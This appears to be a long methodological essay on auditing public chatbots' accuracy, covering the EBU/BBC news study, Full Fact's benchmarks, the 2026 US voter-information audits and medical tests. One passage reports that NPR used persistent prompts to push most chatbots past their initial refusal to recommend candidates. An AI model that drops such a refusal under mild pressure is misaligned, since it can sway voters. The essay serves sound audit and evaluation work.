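All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. In the earlier example, the caseworkers' old table of income limits makes a true accuracy of 85% look like 90%. A judge that had the current rules and made no mistakes would accept 85% of the answers, but judged by the caseworkers' labels, it would seem to reject one right answer in 18. Both Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference would then wrongly raise the estimate from 85% to 90%.

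Real disagreements between judges and people can have the same cause, as the fact-checkers' review for *NewsBench* showed. An auditor should therefore have a second person review a sample of the cases where the judge and the first person disagree. The sample should also include some cases where they agree, since both can miss the same error.

Experts can also be inconsistent without sharing a bias. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Replacing people with a panel of models would not necessarily add independent opinions. In the researchers' own study of scientific papers, different AI reviewers raised similar criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for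 human reviewers.

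## Journalists' and fact-checkers' audits of public chatbots

Newsrooms and fact-checkers have no access to the logs of ChatGPT or Gemini, so they audit these products by entering questions themselves and checking the answers by hand. Checking is slow, so an auditor has to choose whether to cover more questions, more countries or more days. In 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four chatbots a short list of questions. In 2026, the British charity Full Fact asked several chatbots its own list of questions every day for ten weeks.

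### The EBU and BBC study

EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the study behind the toolkit of faults described earlier. Its 22 broadcasters worked in 14 languages and produced 23 sets of answers, because the Finnish broadcaster Yle worked in two of them. For each set, staff asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", starting a new chat each time. The broadcasters excluded refusals, failed queries and answers that nobody was available to review, which left 2,709 of a possible 2,760 answers, all generated between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

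The organisers hid the chatbots' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, or whether the cited sources support the claims
- separation of opinion from fact
- editorialization, or adding a value judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
- context, or whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer

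The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, and counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer can have the right numbers but lack necessary context. For example, in an answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the cited source, scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

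Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Opinion was presented as fact in 6% of answers, and editorialization affected 6% of those that drew on the broadcaster's content. Counting minor issues raises the overall figure to 81%, so the result depends heavily on how "significant" is defined.

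### The choice of questions and products

The EBU and BBC started with a long list of popular searches and kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. They did not consider difficulty, so this was not an adversarial test. The method favours widely covered international stories, which are probably easier for a chatbot than local news. The broadcasters also had to agree on the questions well in advance, which left out most developing stories. Some broadcasters added questions on local and national issues, but the 45% excludes the 353 answers to these.

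The broadcasters tested the free versions with default settings because most people probably use those, and because the broadcasters believe accurate news should not depend on payment. They left out AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, because these often did not appear for news questions at the time. The omission matters more now, because the feature has 2.5 billion users a month, a Google figure cited in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

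In the EBU and BBC study, each prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the blocks while they collected answers. They did this to see how chatbots handled their journalism. The prompts therefore differed from ordinary use, since few people name a broadcaster when they ask a question such as who the Pope is.

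The request may have caused some of the failures. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to check, typically by writing something like "according to Radio France" without a link to Radio France. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have followed the request only in its wording. They could have tested this by asking some of the questions without the request. Without that test, the study can't show how often Gemini makes such claims to people who just ask a question.

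### Thirty questions, asked once

With 2,709 answers, the study looks very precise, but the answers are clustered, with about 90 to each question.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much this reduces precision. Leaving sourcing aside, the study lists the six questions whose answers most often had significant issues and the six whose answers least often did. The rates range from 48% of answers for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" to 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The rates for the other 18 questions must lie between 18%, the highest in the lower group, and 38%, the lowest in the upper group. From these figures, the standard error of the average is about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for 2,709 independent answers. A 95% interval would therefore extend about 4 points on either side, and even that assumes the 30 questions are a random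 sample of all the questions people might ask about the news.

If each broadcaster had asked a different set of 30 questions, the study would have covered 690 questions with the same amount of checking, and the standard error would have been roughly half as large. But the broadcasters would have had to prepare many more questions and could not have compared their results on a common list.

Broadcasters are difficult to compare even with a common list. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 118 answers each, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 36% to 54%. The remaining variation could come from the chatbots' skill in different languages, what each broadcaster had published, or how strict its journalists were. The EBU and BBC warn that they did not design the study to compare countries. They gave reviewers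 written and video instructions with examples, but report no measure of agreement between reviewers at different broadcasters. Four of the broadcasters worked in English and could have rated a sample of one another's answers to measure differences in strictness.

Differences in strictness matter less for comparing chatbots, because every broadcaster rated all four.

Each chatbot also answered each question only once per set, so the study cannot measure consistency. On 28 May, more than five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told Yle in Swedish that he was still the leader of the Catholic Church. Nobody asked again under the same conditions, so this could have been a rare error or ChatGPT's usual answer in Swedish.

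The same problem affects an example that the study labels "Different 'facts' for different users". Asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT that it was the European Union. The user's location may explain the difference, but the chatbots, languages and requested sources also differed.

### Rechecking only the failures

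After the journalists had finished, a team at each broadcaster checked every significant issue to make sure that the evidence was clear and the classification correct. The central team then checked these issues again. The study describes no similar check of answers that the journalists had passed. The teams compared similar cases to resolve inconsistencies, which may have revealed some problems the journalists had missed, but they did not look for such problems systematically.

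Rechecking only the answers that reviewers flagged removes false alarms but leaves misses, so it can only lower the measured failure rate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers have a significant issue, and reviewers notice 400 of these but wrongly flag 50 of the other 500.

| | Answers flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 50% |
| After the first review | 450 | 45% |
| After rechecking only the flagged answers | 400 | 40% |

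Every remaining flag is now correct, but the measured rate is further from the true rate than before, because the false alarms had partly offset the misses.

The broadcasters had good reason to concentrate on the flagged answers, because they were about to criticise four companies publicly and one false accusation could have discredited the whole study. They also have a stake in the outcome, since chatbots may divert readers from their websites and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organisations suing OpenAI. Rechecking the flagged answers helps address the suspicion that the broadcasters exaggerated.

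The EBU and BBC could have estimated how many significant issues reviewers missed by rechecking a random sample of the roughly 1,490 core answers in which reviewers found none. If a second reviewer found a significant issue in 15 of 150 sampled answers, the estimated share of all core answers with such issues would rise from 45% to just over 50%. The EBU and BBC report that reviewing a single answer could take several hours. At two hours each, rechecking 150 answers would take 300 hours, or about 13 hours for each of the 23 sets.

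### How the criterion changes the ranking

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, but it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. The table shows the share of answers with a significant issue. The last row is reported directly in the study, and the other rows are calculated from the counts in its appendix.

| Criterion | Gemini | Perplexity | Copilot | ChatGPT |
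|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 14% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Direct quotes (answers that contain any) | 20% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 15% | 15% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Editorialization (answers that used the broadcaster's content) | 11% | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| Context | 13% | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| Any significant issue | 76% | 30% | 37% | 36% |

Journalists found significant issues with factual accuracy in 94 of Gemini's 675 answers and 135 of ChatGPT's 678. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 10 percentage points for the difference, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Gemini also did better than Perplexity, but the gap is too small to rule out chance.

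The lead over ChatGPT depends on two decisions about what to count. The study's headline accuracy figure also includes inaccurate quotes, which puts all four chatbots between 18% and 22%. Counting minor factual errors as well as significant ones puts Gemini third, with errors in 50% of its answers, behind Copilot (45%) and Perplexity (46%) and just ahead of ChatGPT (51%).

Gemini's overall result is mostly due to sourcing. The study automatically counted any answer without a link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. Another 30% or so had links but had other significant sourcing issues. For example, in an answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News but gave five links, none of them to CBC.

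On the criteria other than sourcing, journalists recorded a total of 343 significant issues in Gemini's answers, about as many as in Copilot's (348) and more than in ChatGPT's (299) or Perplexity's (295). Some answers had several issues, so these totals don't show what share of answers was affected. Copilot did worst on context, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to Copilot's short answers.

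The best criterion depends on who needs the result. A reader who never follows links mainly needs correct facts, while a student who has to check the answer needs working links. Broadcasters also care about false attribution, because it can damage their reputation even when the fact is correct. An overall rate gives these failures equal weight, so an auditor should publish the separate rates beside it, as the EBU and BBC did.

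Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that Claude had the highest average score for source quality, but that its answers contained false claims far more often than ChatGPT's. Source quality is therefore weak evidence of whether an answer is correct.

### Comparison with the BBC's first round

The BBC had tested the same four chatbots on its own in December 2024. Its 45 journalists assessed answers to 100 news questions in seven areas, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers. EBU and BBC compare this with the 37% rate for the BBC's own answers in the second, international round. That round's overall rate of 45% is less comparable because most of the answers came from other broadcasters in other languages.

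The first figure comes from 362 answers and the second from 237, including some to the BBC's own additional questions. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 22 points for the 14-point fall. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, though allowing for answers that share a question would widen the interval. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval for that fall is −1 to 13 points, so accuracy may not have improved.

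Even a real fall would not prove that the chatbots improved, because the test also changed. The second round may have been easier because it had fewer questions on developing stories, which are difficult for chatbots. But the first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which could have hidden some improvement. The EBU and BBC reasonably claim only that the comparison gives a sense of direction. To measure the change properly, the BBC would have had to ask the same kind of product a set of the original questions again, leaving out any whose answers had become much easier to find.

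Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%, and its rate of context issues fell from 36% to 5%, but the later figures come from only about 60 answers.

The products also changed after the second round. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected their answers, but by 16 October, just before publication, it had moved to a version of GPT-5. Gemini's default was still 2.5 Flash. The published ranking therefore compared Gemini's current default model with one that ChatGPT's free version no longer used by default.

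### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's approach is better suited to products that change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They score the answers on five criteria: factuality, timeliness, consistency, transparency (which includes citing good sources and admitting uncertainty) and civic responsibility (which covers balance on questions that matter to democracy). For this first report, staff annotated by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as asylum support and voter ID.

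Many answers were accurate, and none of the models repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or did not reflect a change in a policy or figure. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

Several models also gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Rules on many public services differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Prescriptions, for instance, are free for everyone in Wales, while many adults in England pay for them. An answer that gives the English rule without saying where it applies is wrong for a patient in Cardiff, even though it is correct for most of the UK's population. A checker could count this as a factual error or as a failure to suit the asker, so the rubric has to specify which. An auditor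 can also ask the question both with and without a location. If the chatbot gives the correct Welsh rule when the user mentions Cardiff, it isn't missing the information, and the remedy is to make it ask where users live or list the differences.

Asking each model the same questions every day for ten weeks produces about 70 answers per question, enough to catch many errors that a single try would miss. The order of the answers also helps show whether an error is likely to continue. For example, a chatbot might give last year's benefit rate on 20 of the 70 days. If those are the first 20 days after the rate changed, the chatbot was late to pick up the new rate but has given it since. If they are scattered across the ten weeks, the old rate is probably still among its sources or in its training data, and users may continue to receive it.

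A single change from a wrong answer on Sunday to a right one on Monday may be only ordinary variation, so the benchmark needs the same-day baseline described earlier.

### Testing through a developer channel

Companies often object that an audit tested the wrong product. Full Fact met this objection in a separate trial that began in February 2026. Shortly before publishing each fact check, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim. It found 39 major errors in the first five months, such as accepting a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. The report does not give the number of questions, so an error rate cannot be calculated. The questions were also probably much harder than an average question about the news, because they concerned claims that were already under investigation and often had not yet been debunked.

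Full Fact had accessed the models through an *application programming interface* (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that giving the models links to social media posts instead of the image or video files affected the results. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them.

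The objections are partly fair, since a consumer chatbot may use a different model, instructions and search tool than the API. But Google retested only after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time the published fact checks could have supplied the answers. In the same trial, some models gave corrected answers and cited Full Fact's articles when it asked again after publication. A fair retest would need to enter claims that nobody had yet debunked into the app and the API at the same time.

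The daily benchmark could also influence the answers it measures. Full Fact has published its 22 questions and model answers in an appendix, and it plans further reports over the next year. A chatbot that searches the web could now find the right answers on Full Fact's website and score higher without being any better at similar questions. Publication lets others check the work, so the best solution is probably to publish most questions and keep a comparable set secret. If scores rose only on the published set, the appendix would be the likely cause.

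### Breadth across countries and depth over time

The EBU and BBC study found similar problems in 14 languages, which a British audit could not have shown. The broadcasters asked each question only once, so they could not tell whether an error lasts, whereas Full Fact can. Both audits used few questions, and asking the same 22 for another ten weeks would barely make the results more representative of what people ask.

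Statistical offices face a similar choice in household surveys, and many use a *rotating panel*, in which some households stay in the sample while new ones replace the rest. A chatbot audit could do the same with questions. With 22 questions a day, the auditor might keep ten for the full ten weeks and replace the other 12 each week, for a total of 130 questions. The fixed ten would show changes over time, and the others would give a better estimate of the overall error rate. The auditor would have to establish the correct answers to 108 more questions than if all 22 stayed the same.

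## Voter-information audits of 2026 compared

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, at least four organisations tested how chatbots answer questions about voting and politics. They reported headline failure rates from 0% to 90%, although they tested many of the same products. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions they asked and what they counted as a failure.

### The four studies

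The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the largest study from the consultancy Dewey Square Group. The researchers asked seven AI products popular questions about 63 close races, worded exactly as in Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports interim results from 151,872 answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead voters, for example into missing a deadline.

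*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a test of six models in ten states by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. They asked every model each question once in English and once in Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. Their headline result is that 29% of answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but this covers only the 900 answers to ordinary questions in English.

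Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on many news topics. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The test was probably an early version of Forum AI's *NewsBench*, which has 3,135 prompts and covers the same four companies.

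States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers only ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. The nonprofit found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none from either product in early 2026. States United's press release (2026) gives the total number of answers as nearly 1,000, but the counts in the report add up to 899.

| | IFPG | ISD | Forum AI | States United |
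|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Popular searches about 63 races and voting rules | 15 ordinary and 5 leading questions for each of 10 states | Over 3,100 on many news topics | 3 questions in 6 states, then a longer list in 3 states |
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Overviews, Google AI Mode | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews |
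| Collected | From July 2026 (error rates from October) | June 2026 | By May 2026 | September–October 2025, January–February 2026 |
| Languages | English, plus four questions in Spanish | English and Spanish | Probably English | English |
| Labellers | Not stated in the announcement | Seven analysts, after a first pass by a model; a model for leading questions | Probably a model judge | The organisation's researchers |
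| Failure | A stated fact is outdated or inaccurate | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | Factual error, bias or poor sources | Any verifiable claim is wrong |
| Failure rate | 13.9% | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish | 90% | 8.2% and 6.9%, then 0% |

### Inaccurate or merely incomplete

The failure rate for the 900 English answers in the ISD results depends on what counts as a failure. About 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and a further 16% gave the right basic answer but left out a detail, such as a deadline or a required step, without which a voter could lose their vote. The failure rate is 6% if only inaccurate answers count, 12% if outdated ones are included, and 29% if incomplete ones are included too (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

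IFPG's 13.9% covers only outdated and inaccurate statements, so ISD's 12% is the right comparison. The two figures are close, but the studies' questions and products differed enough that this may be partly luck.

The audits differ on how many of these errors matter. De la Fuente and colleagues treat all 12% as able to mislead a voter. IFPG labelled harm separately and put it at 5.9%, less than half of its error rate. Some errors are clearly serious, such as Muse Spark twice giving Election Day as 4 November, a day late. But ISD's "inaccurate" label also covers false details unrelated to the question, many of which would probably do no harm.

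States United recorded omissions separately, so its 0% does not include them. For example, ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its lists for governor. The published percentages imply that 16 of 18 lists were incomplete, which gives a Wilson interval of 67% to 97%.

The 0% error rate also includes many answers that could not have been wrong. Around 2 February, during the second round, Google replaced its written summaries for many election questions with bare lists of links. Working back from the published percentages, about 161 of the round's 402 answers were such lists and 241 were written answers. If those 241 were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%, compared with 0.7% for all 402. About 35 of the 241 were incomplete lists of candidates. Counting omissions as errors would have raised the 0% to at least 15%, close to ISD's 16% for incomplete answers.

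### One criterion or any of several

Forum AI found that 90% of election answers failed at least one of three criteria. It found factual errors in 36% of answers, so at least 54%, which is most of the failures, failed only on bias, sources or both.

The criterion for sources is demanding. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of answers to foreign policy questions cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. An answer could presumably fail for such a citation even if all its claims were true.

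A combined failure rate can't be lower than the highest single rate or higher than the sum of the single rates. Suppose answers fail on accuracy 36% of the time, on bias 30% and on sources 30%. If the same answers tend to fail on several criteria, the combined rate could be as low as 36%. If the failures are independent it is 69%, and if no answer fails twice it is 96%. Adding a criterion can raise the rate but never lower it, so a study that checks more things will tend to report worse results for the same chatbot. The EBU and BBC study's 45% was also a combined rate, more than double its 20% for accuracy.

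Even Forum AI's 36% is not directly comparable with IFPG's 13.9%, because answers about politics tend to contain more claims than answers about a deadline, so they have more chances to include a false one.

### Voting rules and political questions

IFPG's results for voting logistics differ from those for its full set of questions, which also covers candidates' policies, backgrounds and chances of winning. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. The difference suggests that the chatbots did worse on voting rules than on politics, but "clear factual error" may be a stricter test than "outdated or inaccurate". Applying the same label to both groups would show whether they did.

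Political answers can also be harder to label. On 20 October, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated its data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that 869 of the answers collected by then quoted the firm's numbers. Major poll aggregators had also published those numbers, so a checker using the information available at the time would have marked the answers correct, but would have marked them wrong a week later. These answers make up about 0.6% of the total, which is not negligible compared with an error rate of 5.1%.

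Questions about voting rules vary greatly in difficulty. States United asked for the date of the general election, which is the same in every state. ISD asked how long Arizona voters have to fix a ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. A temporary law sets the 2026 deadline at five calendar days, but five of the six models gave the older deadline of five business days. ISD also chose states for their recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and warns that its results do not represent the whole country. Even among these states, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio.

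These differences could easily explain why ISD found errors in 12% of English answers and States United found none. The two studies share a few questions, such as how to vote by mail in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Researchers can request ISD's full dataset, so they could compare the results for those questions alone.

How directly a question asks about a rule also affects the answer. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits of an ID number on the ballot envelope, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. An audit that asked only narrow questions would have missed most of these omissions.

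Local contests may be even harder for AI services, because less has been written about them. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that the British think tank Demos asked AI services about three constituencies in the 2026 Scottish election and got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions. The errors included invented scandals, wrong election dates and a false claim that voters needed ID at polling stations.

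### Products, access and web search

IFPG's result depended heavily on which products it tested. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products supplied the same number of answers, leaving out Claude and Copilot would lower the overall rate from 13.9% to about 8%. An equally weighted average also doesn't describe the typical voter's experience. States United cites a Pew survey in which 44% of American adults reported using ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot.

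IFPG's result for Claude is hard to reconcile with ISD's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 36% of ISD's English questions, but that figure includes incomplete answers. IFPG's figure of one in three counts only wrong or outdated statements. Anthropic told the American broadcaster NPR that IFPG had collected some answers through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that its internal comparison had found Claude's API and web answers comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

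Using the API cannot by itself explain the difference, because ISD also used an API for every model except Muse Spark. The two studies may have tested different versions of Claude or used different search settings, but IFPG's announcement doesn't specify either. States United used the public versions of both products it tested and found the fewest errors, which fits Anthropic's argument, but its questions were also some of the easiest. As with Full Fact's trial, only a test of both the website and the API on the same day could distinguish between the two explanations.

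Web search probably does not explain the main differences between the studies. ISD switched it on, and both IFPG's answers and ChatGPT's answers to States United contained about ten citations or links on average, so most of them evidently drew on the web. But a model with access to search doesn't always use it, and in ISD's test only a third of the answers without citations were complete. One product in IFPG's audit could also have often answered without searching, even though the average across products was about ten citations. A breakdown of IFPG's errors by product and number of citations would show whether Claude did.

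### The month of collection

Voting rules and the products being audited can both change during an election year. Early in 2026, Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July, so an answer giving the August date was correct on 1 January but wrong when ISD tested Muse Spark in June.

States United attributes the fall in its error rates to better accuracy. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, since about 38 of the 497 answers in the first round were wrong. But the second round dropped North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin and added new questions. It kept all three original questions, so the organisation could make a fair comparison by publishing the first round's error rates for just Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

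Later results make it less certain that the improvement lasted. ChatGPT made no errors in States United's second round, but IFPG found in October that one in ten of ChatGPT's voting answers was wrong or outdated. ChatGPT may have become worse, the rules may have changed, or IFPG's questions may have been harder. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because no organisation asked ChatGPT the same questions in both winter and autumn.

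The timing also ruined one of States United's experiments, which tested whether Google gives different answers to someone who often reads claims that elections are rigged. The researchers used an account with that browsing history, but they collected all 79 of its responses on or after the day Google began returning bare links, so they had no written answers to compare with those from a private browser window. Researchers at MIT are also studying how answers vary by user. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they told the New York Times it was too early for definite conclusions about accuracy or bias.

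### English and Spanish

Every model in ISD's test did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers to ordinary questions fell from 71% to 55%. The drop was 7 points for GPT-5.5 and more than 20 for Muse Spark and DeepSeek. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap. Its 95% interval would run from about 5 to 27 points even if all six models always got the same verdict on a question, which would leave only 150 independent results in each language.

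Omissions account for about 10 of the 16 points, and outdated or inaccurate answers for the other six. Spanish answers were about as long as English ones but more often left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of ID. Some also confused polling places with county election offices because of literal translation.

The models may have searched the web less often in Spanish. About one in six Spanish answers to the leading questions contained no links, compared with 3% of English answers. Of the Spanish answers to ordinary questions that lacked citations, fewer than one in ten were complete. If answers without citations were as common for ordinary questions as for leading ones, about 64% of the remaining Spanish answers would have been complete. That is 7 or 8 points below the English rate, so missing searches could account for roughly half of the gap in completeness between the two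 languages.

The English and Spanish prompts were not always equivalent. In Michigan, the English question about voting by mail also asked whether voters have to request a ballot before every election, while the Spanish version did not. A Spanish answer would therefore be more likely to omit that detail. A mismatch in one question of 150 can't explain a 16-point gap, but an auditor should have a bilingual checker compare all the prompts before collecting answers.

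After labelling, ISD's analysts re-examined the 25 questions on which the English and Spanish labels differed most. This can catch mistakes that exaggerated the gap between the two languages' labels but not mistakes that hid it, so any corrections would have tended to make the gap smaller.

On the leading questions, the gap almost disappeared: the models rejected 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and 89% in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the language gap depends on context. The change of rubric may matter as much, because a model could pass by rejecting the claim even if it left out useful details. When they measured whether answers also directed users to official sources, the rate was 81% in English and 69% in Spanish.

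Among the voting questions that IFPG asked in both Spanish and English, 32% of Spanish queries and 14% of English ones produced a refusal, an error or no answer. The announcement does not separate these outcomes, which have different causes, or give rates for each product. For example, Google sometimes shows no AI summary above its search results, which differs from a chatbot declining to help.

It also does not explain whether non-answers count in the denominator of the 13.9%. If they do, and made up 14% of that sample, the error rate among answers would be about 16%. Counting them would matter more in Spanish, where a product could seem more accurate because it answered less often.

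### What the companies replied

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by NPR the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported IFPG's results and a small test by NPR itself. NPR described three imaginary New York voters (one liberal, one conservative and one independent) to five chatbots and asked whom each voter should vote for. All five chatbots declined at first. When NPR pressed them, for example by saying that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates for the liberal and conservative voters.

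Bot Mutiny's summary gives the companies' replies. OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to get a particular response, and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that Claude had matched candidates to the criteria in the prompts, and that the company had since updated Claude's instructions. It also said that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations in a sample from late September. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, Meta pointed to its total spending on safety and security, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

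A few persistent prompts are enough to test whether the chatbots' refusals hold up. OpenAI's objection would be good if NPR had claimed to measure how often chatbots recommend candidates. Anthropic's figure addresses frequency, but it covers one week, more than a month before the election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races. OpenAI's objection also doesn't apply to IFPG's questions about voting rules, which came from popular searches.

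Companies made similar objections to an earlier audit. In January 2024, election officials and other experts at an AI Democracy Projects workshop rated five models' answers to 26 voter questions for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness (AI Democracy Projects, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, 2024). Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

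A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless", according to CBS News, because the test did not closely match how people use chatbots. Meta also pointed out that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not the product the public used. Meta reported that when it put the same prompts to its consumer chatbot, most answers directed users to authoritative sources. Those answers may still have been inaccurate, since a chatbot can give a voter the wrong deadline even when it links to a page with the correct date.

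## Audits in medicine, finance and law

Medical, financial and legal answers usually need a professional to judge them, whereas a careful reader can check a chatbot's answer about a voting deadline against an official website. The right answer in these fields also often depends on facts about the person who asked. Auditors therefore have fewer labeled answers to work with, and their results depend even more on what they count as a failure.

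### Medical questions that strain the models

A fifth of the answers in a medical test of five chatbots were "highly problematic", according to Houston's *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (2026), an Irish Times column. The figure comes from a study that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

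The researchers imitated common health queries but worded the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or harmful advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). They also chose subjects where misinformation is common. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* quotes one question that assumes raw milk is healthy, "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" Others were more neutral, such as "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?"

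Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the questions were open-ended, the rate of highly problematic answers was 32% for those and 7% for questions with a set choice of answers. A different mix of questions could have produced almost any overall rate between those two figures.

The models were also old by the time newspapers reported the figure. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022, and Grok 2, from August 2024.

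Some reports of the study changed its meaning. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the chatbots did not differ significantly in quality. The 29 probably includes Grok's "somewhat problematic" answers. Cha writes that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but the study's figure is one in five of all answers, or about two in five of the problematic ones.

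### Questions from search engines

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues used 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" They took 91 from a Google dataset and gathered another 131 by the same method, mostly to cover children's and women's health. They kept only questions that ask for advice, because bad answers to these are the most likely to cause harm. Between September and December 2024, they entered each question into the public websites of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI with no further instructions, and collected 888 answers.

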